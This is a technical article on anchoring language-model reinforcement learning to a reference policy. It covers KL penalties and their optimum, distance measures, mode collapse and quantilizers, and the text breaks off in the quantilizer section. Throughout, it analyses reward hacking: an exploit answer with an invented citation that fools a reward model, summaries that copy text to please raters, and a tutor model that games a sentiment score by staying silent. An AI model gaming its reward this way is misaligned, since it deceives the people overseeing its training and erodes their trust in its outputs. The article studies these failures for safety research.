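# Which policy an AI should be anchored to in alignment training, and what each choice permits

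## What does it mean to anchor a policy to another policy?

Developers usually first train a language model to predict text, which gives a pretrained model. They often then train it further on example answers, which gives a fine-tuned model. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. At this last stage, developers often penalize the model for behaving differently from a reference model, called the anchor. The choice of anchor strongly affects which behaviors training can produce.

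Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. For this question, it gives every possible answer some probability. The designers want an accurate and useful answer, and an answer's true reward is how well it meets that aim. Developers cannot observe true reward, so they train the chatbot on a proxy reward, often the output of a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. If raters like confident answers with citations, a confident answer with an invented citation may outscore an honest one. Gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward is called reward hacking. Anchoring the chatbot to another policy means penalizing it during training for moving away from that policy, which is called the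 anchor or reference policy. The anchor could be, for instance, the same chatbot before reinforcement learning began.

### The objective and its optimum

In its most common form, anchored training maximizes

J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the anchor, and E[r] is the average proxy reward of the answers that π gives. KL(π‖π₀) is the KL divergence from the trained policy to the anchor: the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π comes to favor answers that the anchor seldom gives. The coefficient β sets the price of one nat in units of reward. (Other measures of distance exist, and they punish rare answers differently.)

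In practice, the penalty is subtracted from the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracted β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward of each answer y. If the model now gives an answer ten times as often as the anchor would, that answer loses 2.3β points. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a developer can also apply the penalty token by token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the expected per-token divergences add up to the divergence over the whole answer, as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

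What policy does this objective favor? Fix one prompt and write the objective out as a sum over answers:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·[log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms are, up to sign, the logarithm of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which is the anchor's probability reweighted by reward. These weights do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, Z = Σ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), to get a proper distribution:

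π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the sum gives

J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique best policy is π*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains this derivation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt toward reward.

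The formula also holds in tasks with many steps, except that the tilt at each step depends on the action's long-run value, which is the remaining rewards minus the remaining penalties. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives this single-step version.

### Four possible answers

Suppose the chatbot has four possible answers to a prompt. The anchor gives a plain answer with probability 0.60, a careful answer with probability 0.39, and an exploit, which is an answer that fools the reward model, with probability 0.01. It never gives the fourth answer. The proxy rewards are 1, 2, 5 and 10, in that order. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a different anchor, which gives the exploit a probability of only 0.0001 and the careful answer 0.3999.

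| | Plain | Careful | Exploit | Fourth answer | Exploit, if the anchor gives it 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 46% | 49% | 6% | 0% | 0.06% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 27% | 48% | 25% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 0% | 8% |

At β = 1, the exploit goes from one answer in a hundred to one in four. It stops there because its penalty grows as it becomes more frequent. The policy gives the exploit about 25 times as often as the anchor does, so the penalty is log 25, or 3.2 points, which leaves a net score of 1.8. The careful answer has a penalty of 0.2 and also nets 1.8. The plain answer is rarer than under the anchor, so its penalty is negative, and it also nets 1.8. Every answer that the optimal policy gives has the same net score. If one had a higher net score, shifting probability toward it would raise the objective.

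Now suppose the designers would score the exploit at 0 and agree with the reward model about the plain and careful answers. The anchor earns an average true reward of 1.38. Training raises this to 1.43 at β = 2 but lowers it to 1.23 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 0.5, while proxy reward keeps rising as β falls. With the other anchor, which produces the exploit less often, training on the same reward model raises true reward from 1.40 to 1.64 at β = 1 and 1.69 at β = 0.5.

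That protection weakens as β falls. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer in the anchor has the same effect on its odds as lowering its reward by β·log 100, or 4.6β points. That is a large penalty at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 it is little more than one point, and the rarer exploit still gets 98% of the probability.

### What stays impossible and what only costs more

The fourth answer never appears, although it has twice the reward of the exploit, because its anchor probability is zero and zero times any exponential is zero. A policy's support is the set of answers it gives with more than zero probability. As long as rewards are finite, the optimal policy has exactly the same support as its anchor for every β above zero. As β shrinks toward zero, the exploit's share approaches 100% and the fourth answer's share stays at zero. At β = 0, the anchor no longer has any effect, and the fourth answer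 becomes the only optimum.

If an answer has nonzero probability under the anchor, a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for making it more common. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds this effect in terms of the density ratio, which is an answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the anchor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the density ratio at the optimum lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). At β = 1, this means no answer can become even three times as common, but the bound is nearly useless when β is small. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for one summarization task and 0.03 for another, with rewards scaled so that one point was one standard deviation among the anchor's answers. At the optimum, if one answer scores one standard deviation higher than another, its probability relative to the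 other's increases by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and about 300 trillion in the second.

This matters because a language model's usual output layer gives every token some positive probability. The anchor can therefore in principle produce any string, and "never" means "too rarely for anyone to see." Such strings stay unseen in practice partly because training falls short of the optimum. A training run learns from the answers it samples, and two million samples will almost certainly miss an answer with a probability of one in a trillion, unless training first makes similar answers more common.

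Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a trained policy fell short of the optimal one in an experiment where they knew the reward function exactly. They estimated the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the anchor and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, their policy still received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, and more training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at modest divergences, because larger ones would have required too many samples. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, but a short run may end well before reaching it.

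In their summarization models, a rare behavior became common. On a dataset of Reddit posts, the pretrained model opened its summary with the first three words of the post 1.3% of the time, which rose to 28.3% after training on 60,000 human comparisons. On news articles, the rate rose from 10.4% to 77.6%. This seems to have been partly reward hacking. Raters preferred the copied summaries to ones that people had written, 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts, and the researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying because it was quick to check. But copying also made the summaries more accurate. Of 30 summaries, 26 contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 from the pretrained model. The anchor had no bearing on which of these explanations was right. It already copied occasionally, and the reward made copying more frequent.

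In a starker case, Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write cheerful continuations of stories when a bug flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the opening. The anchor kept the text fluent but didn't prevent explicit writing, which was well within the anchor's support.

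One more property of the optimum follows from dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another. Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the anchor's odds between them. Suppose a math problem has two correct solutions, and the anchor is 99 times as likely to give the first as the second. If a checker gives both full marks, the optimal policy is also 99 times as likely to give the first. For safety, this means the anchor's good and bad tendencies both persist wherever the reward does not distinguish between answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not change these odds. They propose changing the reward instead, by adding points to good answers that the anchor rarely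 gives.

### The anchor as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The anchor is the prior, the distribution over answers before any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the optimal policy π* is the posterior. The paper makes this literal for rewards that are never positive, with β = 1. For example, let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the anchor's text given that it is inoffensive. Training approximates this posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

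The four answers fit the pattern. Before training, the odds of the exploit against the careful answer are 1 to 39. The exploit scores three points more, so at β = 1 the evidence favors it by a factor of exp(3), about 20. Multiplying these gives posterior odds of roughly 1 to 2, as in the table. At β = 0.5 the factor is exp(6), about 400, and the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the exploit. A lower β makes the reward stronger evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, from a modest update under strong penalties to treating the observation as "absolute truth."

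The Bayesian vocabulary is most useful because it lets Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can go wrong on its own. The exploit's 25% share is a fault in the target, which the anchor, the reward and β together determine, so a better training algorithm would only reach the bad target sooner. Training is also optional, because anyone who can sample from the anchor can approach the same posterior by discarding or reweighting its answers, without changing the model. Reward can remove answers from the anchor's support, though it cannot add any. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, the designers give every answer that contains a curse a likelihood of zero, and the other answers keep their relative odds.

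The word "evidence" can mislead here, because the likelihood encodes a decision to treat the reward as correct, whereas in ordinary inference it describes how observations arise. A flawed reward model therefore concentrates the posterior on the wrong outputs. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can be exploited and that their account helps little in choosing settings such as β.

Without an anchor, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they also make the stronger claim that the KL penalty prevents it. That claim has held up less well, because the penalty prevents collapse only when β is large enough. GX-Chen and colleagues show that at the low values common in practice, the target distribution itself concentrates on a narrow set of answers, so a collapsed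 policy may be optimizing the objective correctly. The 90% share at β = 0.5 is a mild example of this concentration.

### When the anchor is uniform

An anchor need not come from a trained model. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added an entropy bonus to the reward, a payment for keeping the policy random so that it goes on exploring. This turns out to be anchoring under another name. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity behind it:

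−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y)·log π₀(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. If the anchor is uniform over N answers, log π₀(y) equals −log N for every answer, so the second term is constant and only the entropy depends on the policy.

A uniform anchor therefore preserves variety but carries no information about which answers are sensible. If the four answers each have an anchor probability of 0.25, training at β = 1 gives 99.3% of the probability to the fourth answer, which the original anchor ruled out. The problem is worse for language, because almost every string of random tokens is gibberish, and a uniform anchor gives gibberish the same probability as sensible text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly distinguishes between using the penalty to encourage exploration, with a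 uniform reference, and using it to keep the policy close to a pretrained model.

### Where the method came from

Control theorists were studying anchoring by 2007, under the name KL control, in agents penalized for departing from a default policy. Some later methods used the uniform distribution as the default, and others used the policy from the previous round of training. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a model trained on data. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, froze a copy as the "prior policy," and used reinforcement learning to teach the rules of music theory while penalizing distance from the copy. They did the same with text strings that encode molecules. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. OpenAI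 then used it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method, which fine-tunes a model on example answers, trains a reward model, and then runs reinforcement learning with a per-token penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), training with β = 0, which removes the KL penalty, is now common on tasks whose answers a program can check, while interest in the penalty centers on tasks without such a check, where reward hacking is a danger.

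### Three reasons for anchoring

Papers give several reasons for a developer to keep a policy near the anchor, often in the same sentence, but these reasons do not all support the same choice of anchor.

One reason to anchor a policy to another is that the developer trusts the anchor. Brown and colleagues define the reference as a "known (reliable)" policy. If that description is accurate, closeness to the anchor is valuable in itself, because a policy that seldom does anything its anchor would not do inherits some of the anchor's safety. But a model trained to predict internet text is reliably fluent and, as the sign-flip bug showed, not necessarily safe. This reason favors an anchor whose bad actions are extremely rare, even if it is not very capable.

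A developer may instead use an anchor because they distrust the reward. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within "the range where r is valid." A reward model learns from a sample of answers, and its scores for very different answers are extrapolations. The InstructGPT team likewise added their penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. On this view, the anchor needs to resemble whatever policy produced the answers that people rated, but it need not be a good policy. The developer can also collect fresh ratings on the new policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which Ziegler and colleagues found important for summarization. Retraining doesn't address the concern of a developer who uses an anchor because they trust it.

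The remaining reason to anchor a policy is that training would otherwise destroy skills. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep what their network had learned from real melodies, because no one could write a reward function for musical beauty. In their story task, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only style and relied on the KL term to preserve coherence and topic. In principle, this approach can work perfectly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward corrects only the places where the anchor differs from the desired behavior, and the optimum matches that behavior exactly.

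InstructGPT is evidence that the penalty alone may not be enough. Its performance on public language benchmarks fell despite the penalty, and its developers responded by mixing ordinary text-prediction training back in. A likely explanation is that the penalty applied only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so behavior on other prompts could drift. A developer concerned only about lost skills can use that kind of fix and might not need an anchor at all.

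In the early experiments, one model could serve all three purposes. The pretrained GPT-2 had the skills, it wrote the first answers that people rated, and nobody expected it to do much harm. One model no longer serves all three once raters begin to judge a later policy's answers. The reward model is then most reliable near that later policy, which may already have learned the exploit, while the policy that the developers had reason to trust is still the old one.

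## How much can a policy change within a fixed distance of its anchor?

Whichever policy developers choose as the anchor, they also have to choose how to measure distance from it. The measure determines how common a rare, harmful behavior may become. Suppose the anchor does something disastrous once in a million answers. Depending on the measure, a trained policy that stays within its limit could do the same thing once in ten thousand answers or nearly every time.

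### Four ways to limit the change

Let E be the harmful event, p its probability under the anchor π₀, and μ its probability under the trained policy π.

The strictest of the four limits caps the density ratio. If no answer may become more than C times as likely as it was under the anchor, then adding up all the answers that count as E gives

μ ≤ C·p

A developer could instead limit the chi-squared divergence:

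χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

The right-hand side is the average density ratio, over answers drawn from π, minus one. A few answers can have ratios far above the average as long as the policy seldom gives them. To find the highest possible μ, look for the cheapest way of reaching it. The cheapest way multiplies the probability of every answer in E by the same factor, μ/p, and the probability of every other answer by (1 − μ)/(1 − p), because any unevenness within either group adds to the sum of squares. The cost is then (μ − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and so

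μ ≤ p + √(χ²·p(1 − p))

For a rare event, this is roughly the square root of χ²·p.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which shrinks large ratios: a ratio of a million counts as 13.8. Even scaling is again the cheapest route, and it costs

κ(μ) = μ·log(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives this as the price of raising a model's share of correct answers, but the formula works just as well for harmful ones. It has no neat inverse. For rare events, though, a simple bound comes close:

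μ ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/p)

At μ = 1 the price is log(1/p), so 13.8 nats are enough to turn a one-in-a-million event into a certainty.

Total variation ignores ratios altogether. It is half the sum of |π(y) − π₀(y)|, which is the amount of probability that training has moved from some answers to others. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any single event. Therefore

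μ ≤ p + TV

### The one-in-a-million event

We can compare the limits fairly by setting each one so that the same policy just satisfies it. Here that policy is a simple quantilizer, which samples only from the best-scoring 1% of the anchor's answers. It makes those answers 100 times as likely and never gives any others. Its maximum density ratio to the anchor is 100, chi-squared is 99, KL is log 100 or 4.6 nats, and total variation is 0.99.

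This policy can make a one-in-a-million event happen at most once in ten thousand answers. Other policies within the same limits can go much further:

| Limit | Set at | Highest μ if p is one in a million | Highest μ if p is one in a trillion | Highest μ if p is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| KL | 4.6 nats | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0 |
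| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The KL row matters most in practice. A policy that causes the disaster in 38% of its answers can have the same KL divergence from the anchor, 4.6 nats, as one that causes it in 0.01%, so a developer who knows only the divergence can't tell them apart. Making the disaster a million times rarer in the anchor only halves the 38%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of p.

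A KL limit would have to be about 0.00036 nats to match the protection of the density cap. A policy under that limit could hardly learn anything, since it could raise the frequency of a behavior that the anchor shows half the time to only 51.3%. Even 0.1 nats, which looks like a tight limit, lets the probability of the one-in-a-million event reach 1.2%.

These are worst cases, because a policy makes the event as likely as the limit allows only if that raises proxy reward more than any other change of the same size in nats. But developers most need the anchor to work in that situation, since the reward itself prevents the event when the event lowers it.

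Most training penalizes distance from the anchor at a rate of β per nat but doesn't limit it, so the final distance is hard to predict. Suppose an event that the anchor produces one time in a million earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the event 2% of the time, at a distance of 0.2 nats. At β = 0.05, it produces the event 99.8% of the time, at 13.8 nats. Dymetman makes a similar point about correct answers, noting that to be right 90% of the time, a model needs β = 0.23 if its anchor is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if its anchor is right half the time.

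Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem while training a language model in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never began to improve. They replaced the penalty with a network built to have a fixed KL budget, which limits the total divergence over a whole episode.

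### Why total variation fails even with a perfect anchor

A total-variation limit of 0.01 would require the policy to agree with the anchor on 99% of its probability. Even so, a theorem proved by Cohen and colleagues should discourage developers from using total variation. Under a total-variation limit, the best policy raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal for the reward. This holds even if the anchor is the trusted policy itself, with no errors of imitation.

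The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit gave some non-optimal action more probability than the anchor does. We could then move a small part of that excess to a course of action that is optimal at every step. Removing the probability brings the policy closer to the anchor by the amount moved, and adding it elsewhere takes the policy away by at most the same amount. The new policy is therefore no further from the anchor than the original but earns more reward, so the original can't have been the best policy within the limit.

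The four answers from the previous section show the result. The anchor gives the plain answer with probability 0.60, the careful one with 0.39 and the exploit with 0.01, and it never gives the fourth. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2, 5 and 10, respectively. With a total-variation limit of 0.1, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward moves 0.1 of probability from the plain answer, which has the lowest reward, to the fourth answer. The careful answer's probability stays at 0.39, although its reward is higher than the plain answer's and the anchor already gives it often.

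If the proxy reward were accurate, the fourth answer would be an improvement on the anchor. Cohen and colleagues, however, are concerned with settings where reward-optimal behavior is bad. They prefer KL because an outcome that is impossible under the anchor stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. But a language model used as an anchor gives few outcomes a probability of exactly zero, and the guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that are merely rare. For those, the KL row of the table applies.

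### The direction of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖π₀), averages over what the trained policy does, so it is large when the policy often does things the anchor would rarely do. Forward KL, or KL(π₀‖π), averages over what the anchor does, so it is large when the policy rarely does things the anchor would often do.

Reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy for adding answers that the anchor almost never gives, but penalizes it much less for dropping answers that the anchor does give. For an added answer, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is large, and it becomes infinite as the anchor's probability goes to zero. A dropped answer contributes nothing to the sum, but its probability has to move to other answers, which raises the KL. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, goes a little too far in describing a policy under reverse KL as able to collapse to a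 single mode "without penalty". If the policy keeps only a share m of what the anchor does, in the anchor's own proportions, the penalty is log(1/m). For example, if the anchor expresses uncertainty in one answer out of ten, a policy that never does so can have a penalty of only 0.1 nats. Developers therefore can't rely much on the penalty to preserve caveats or refusals.

Forward KL has the opposite weakness. It is infinite if the policy never does something the anchor does, so any forward-KL limit rules out the top-1% policy. But it increases very little when the policy adds new behavior. A limit of 4.6 nats would let the policy produce an event 99% of the time, whether the anchor produced it once in a million times or never.

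A forward-KL penalty has the same flaw. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the optimum:

π(y) = β·π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the top-scoring answer lies outside the anchor's support, Λ can't fall below that answer's reward, and any probability left over goes to that answer. For the four answers at β = 1, Λ is 10, the plain and careful answers keep 7% and 5%, and the fourth answer gets 88%. With reverse KL at the same β, the fourth answer has zero probability.

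This matters in practice because some developers who mean to use reverse KL may not be doing so. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training code turns the penalty into updates. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers, estimates reverse KL from samples and adds the estimate directly to its loss function. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient, taken one token at a time, is that of forward KL instead of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also remark that GRPO may have used forward KL by accident.

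The difference between forward and reverse KL matters for actions the anchor rarely takes. With a standard output layer, the forward-KL gradient on a token's score is the policy's probability minus the anchor's. If the policy picks a token half the time, the pull back toward the anchor is about 0.5, and it is almost the same whether the anchor picked that token once in a thousand times or once in a trillion. The reverse-KL pull would keep growing as the anchor's probability shrank.

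Reverse KL may also give better results on ordinary benchmarks. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL outperformed forward KL when training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers too random. But mathematics with a reliable checker hardly tests whether a penalty prevents bad behavior.

### How variety disappears

Much research in 2025 and 2026 has dealt with the behaviors that a policy loses in training. In mode collapse, a policy keeps producing one kind of good answer and stops producing the others. A common explanation is the direction of the KL penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods that minimize reverse KL are prone to collapse, and *SAGE* (2026) describes such training as reinforcing the anchor's most likely answers and suppressing its rare ones.

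GX-Chen and colleagues think the collapse comes from the target distribution rather than the direction of the KL penalty. The textbook picture, in which reverse KL seeks one peak and forward KL spreads over all of them, comes from fitting a simple shape such as a bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. A policy flexible enough to match every peak can do so under either direction. The reward, the anchor, β and the type of penalty together define the target, which they argue often has only one peak. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that are equally likely under the anchor makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely in the target, so even a perfect optimizer would collapse.

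They tested this by training a Qwen model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the anchor already preferred. This fits their theory less well than it first appears, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the anchor's odds between the two numbers. That optimum explains a complete collapse only if the anchor hardly ever gave one of them. Otherwise, the training process itself must have helped push the model toward a single answer.

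*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers one explanation for collapse. A policy learns from the answers it samples, so the more frequent of two equally good answers is reinforced more and becomes more frequent still. The KL penalty opposes this feedback without removing its cause. The paper calls collapse inevitable, which is fair for training on reward alone. When the penalty's coefficient β is above zero, however, the objective has a single optimum, where equally good answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the anchor. A run that collapses further than this has not reached the optimum.

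Dymetman explains the collapse by suggesting that the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. When answers are simply right or wrong, that policy approaches a filtered anchor as β shrinks, where the wrong answers disappear and the right ones keep their old proportions, so it does not collapse. But a network can memorize one right answer more easily than it can spread probability correctly over all of them. Dymetman built a toy case with sequences of three symbols, correct whenever the first symbol matches the last, and a policy that sees only the preceding symbol. This policy has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last, but it can make them match by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them.

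Another policy of the same limited kind stays much closer to the filtered anchor, but KL-penalized training never produces it. Few developers would want that policy, however, because it is right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the anchor. Real language models also remember far more than one symbol, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction.

Collapse can also reduce accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five different recipes, one of which included a KL penalty. Under every recipe, accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly. They also proved that if one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. This result is the exponential formula from the previous section applied to groups of answers.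 It shows that no single β prevents this concentration for every reward, but it doesn't show that KL penalties are ineffective.

A strong enough penalty can preserve variety, but how much it lowers the success rate depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values of β up to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept the variety score at 0.93, close to the untrained model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts was correct in 83% of cases. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut that success rate to 21%, while a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions reached 82%.

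Some remedies for collapse also remove the anchor's protection. GX-Chen and colleagues add exactly enough reward to rare answers that score above a threshold to cancel the anchor's preference for common ones. Their method improved both reward and variety on creative writing prompts. But on the four answers, with β = 1 and a threshold of 2, it gives the exploit the same probability as the careful answer, 39%. The exploit still gets 39% if its probability under the anchor is only one in ten thousand, whereas the ordinary penalty would hold it to 0.3%. The method is sensible when the developer trusts every high score, but with a flawed reward model it makes rare mistakes that score highly as likely as common good answers.

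### Limiting the support instead of the shape

The KL penalty discourages any change in the anchor's relative probabilities, including changes that make a model more accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, call this matching the anchor's shape and propose preserving its support instead. The eight next tokens that the anchor ranks highest at each step form what they call a safe manifold, and the policy may become arbitrarily confident within this set.

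They chose eight after testing a Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 problems. Given the start of a reference solution, the model's first choice for the next token matched the solution 84% of the time, and its top eight choices included the solution's token 97.5% of the time. A policy that collapsed onto the first choice would therefore lose about one in six of the solution's tokens.

Wang and colleagues' method acts only when an answer does worse than average. Ordinary training then lowers the probability of the tokens in that answer, and most of the freed probability goes to the tokens that were already most likely. Their method also raises the probability of the rest of the anchor's eight most likely tokens. On mathematics benchmarks, they report accuracy up to 6% higher than with KL penalties, and they recovered 1.5% to 3.3% of the success rate over many attempts, which standard training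 tends to reduce.

"Safe" here means likely under the anchor. The method offers little protection against a flawed reward, because high-scoring answers never trigger the pull, even when they exploit the reward. Turning the set into a hard limit would help only partly. Tokens outside the top eight would become impossible, but a token inside could still go from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty, because the limit wouldn't cap the density ratio. These changes compound over an answer. If a policy made 20 choices that the anchor would each make once in a thousand times, the anchor would produce the same sequence with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, even though every token would be within the limit.

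A hard limit would also exclude good answers. If misses were independent, a 100-token reference solution would have every token in the top eight only about 8% of the time, though other correct solutions might still fit within the limit.

### Per-token and total divergence

The same compounding makes per-token KL figures misleading. Divergences add up across tokens, so an average of 0.05 nats per token, which seems negligible, comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. That is enough for a policy to always give an answer that the anchor would give about twice in 10²² attempts. Density ratios multiply across tokens, so a cap of 1.05 on each token allows a ratio of about 10²¹ over the same length.

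A policy can also concentrate its divergence in a small part of its output. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and limited its divergence from the anchor to 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, an average of less than 0.08 nats per token. The teacher used much of this allowance in the first few turns by saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral. After a few empty turns, the anchor assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

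When the researchers lengthened the conversation without changing the total divergence budget, the per-token divergence fell but the behavior did not improve. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence.

A limit on total distance from the anchor does restrain a policy that has to keep departing from it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a policy departs from its anchor by at least some fixed amount at a constant share of tokens, the total penalty grows in proportion to the length of the text. It argues from this that the penalty outweighs what a model would gain by abandoning real reasoning. The proof is sound, but the teacher's silence shows how its assumption of repeated departures can fail. The anchor predicts each token from the text so far, and the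 policy wrote part of that text. Once the policy has changed the context enough, it can match the anchor's predictions token by token and still be doing something that the anchor would almost never have started.

Because divergence from the anchor adds up over time, a policy can also copy the anchor for most of an episode and then use all of its allowed divergence in one late departure. A monitor that tracked the running average would detect no problem until then.

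Some training code doesn't correctly penalize the total divergence of a sequence. An early token affects the divergence at every later one, because it changes what the policy writes about. Shah and colleagues show that when developers put the penalty in the loss function, as GRPO does, the updates leave out this effect. Each token is penalized only for its own divergence, so the penalty doesn't discourage an early token that leads to high divergence later. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, gives the correct gradient for the whole sequence. In experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, that version trained stably and outperformed the alternatives on both the training task and science questions outside it.

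## What does a quantilizer permit, and where does its base distribution come from?

Of the limits compared in the previous section, a cap on the density ratio protects best against rare disasters. A quantilizer is the agent that earns the most proxy reward under such a cap. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would pick at random among the more profitable things a person might do, instead of looking for the most profitable strategy.

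### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy reward for each action, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and an anchor π₀, called the base distribution. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would push the total past q, it keeps only the part of that action's probability that fits. It then divides the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to one, and samples from the result. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it chooses the action with the highest proxy reward among those the base distribution ever takes.

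The table applies this to the chatbot's answers, omitting the fourth, which has zero probability under the base distribution. As before, the exploit has a proxy reward of 5 but a true reward of 0.

| q | Plain | Careful | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
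| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |

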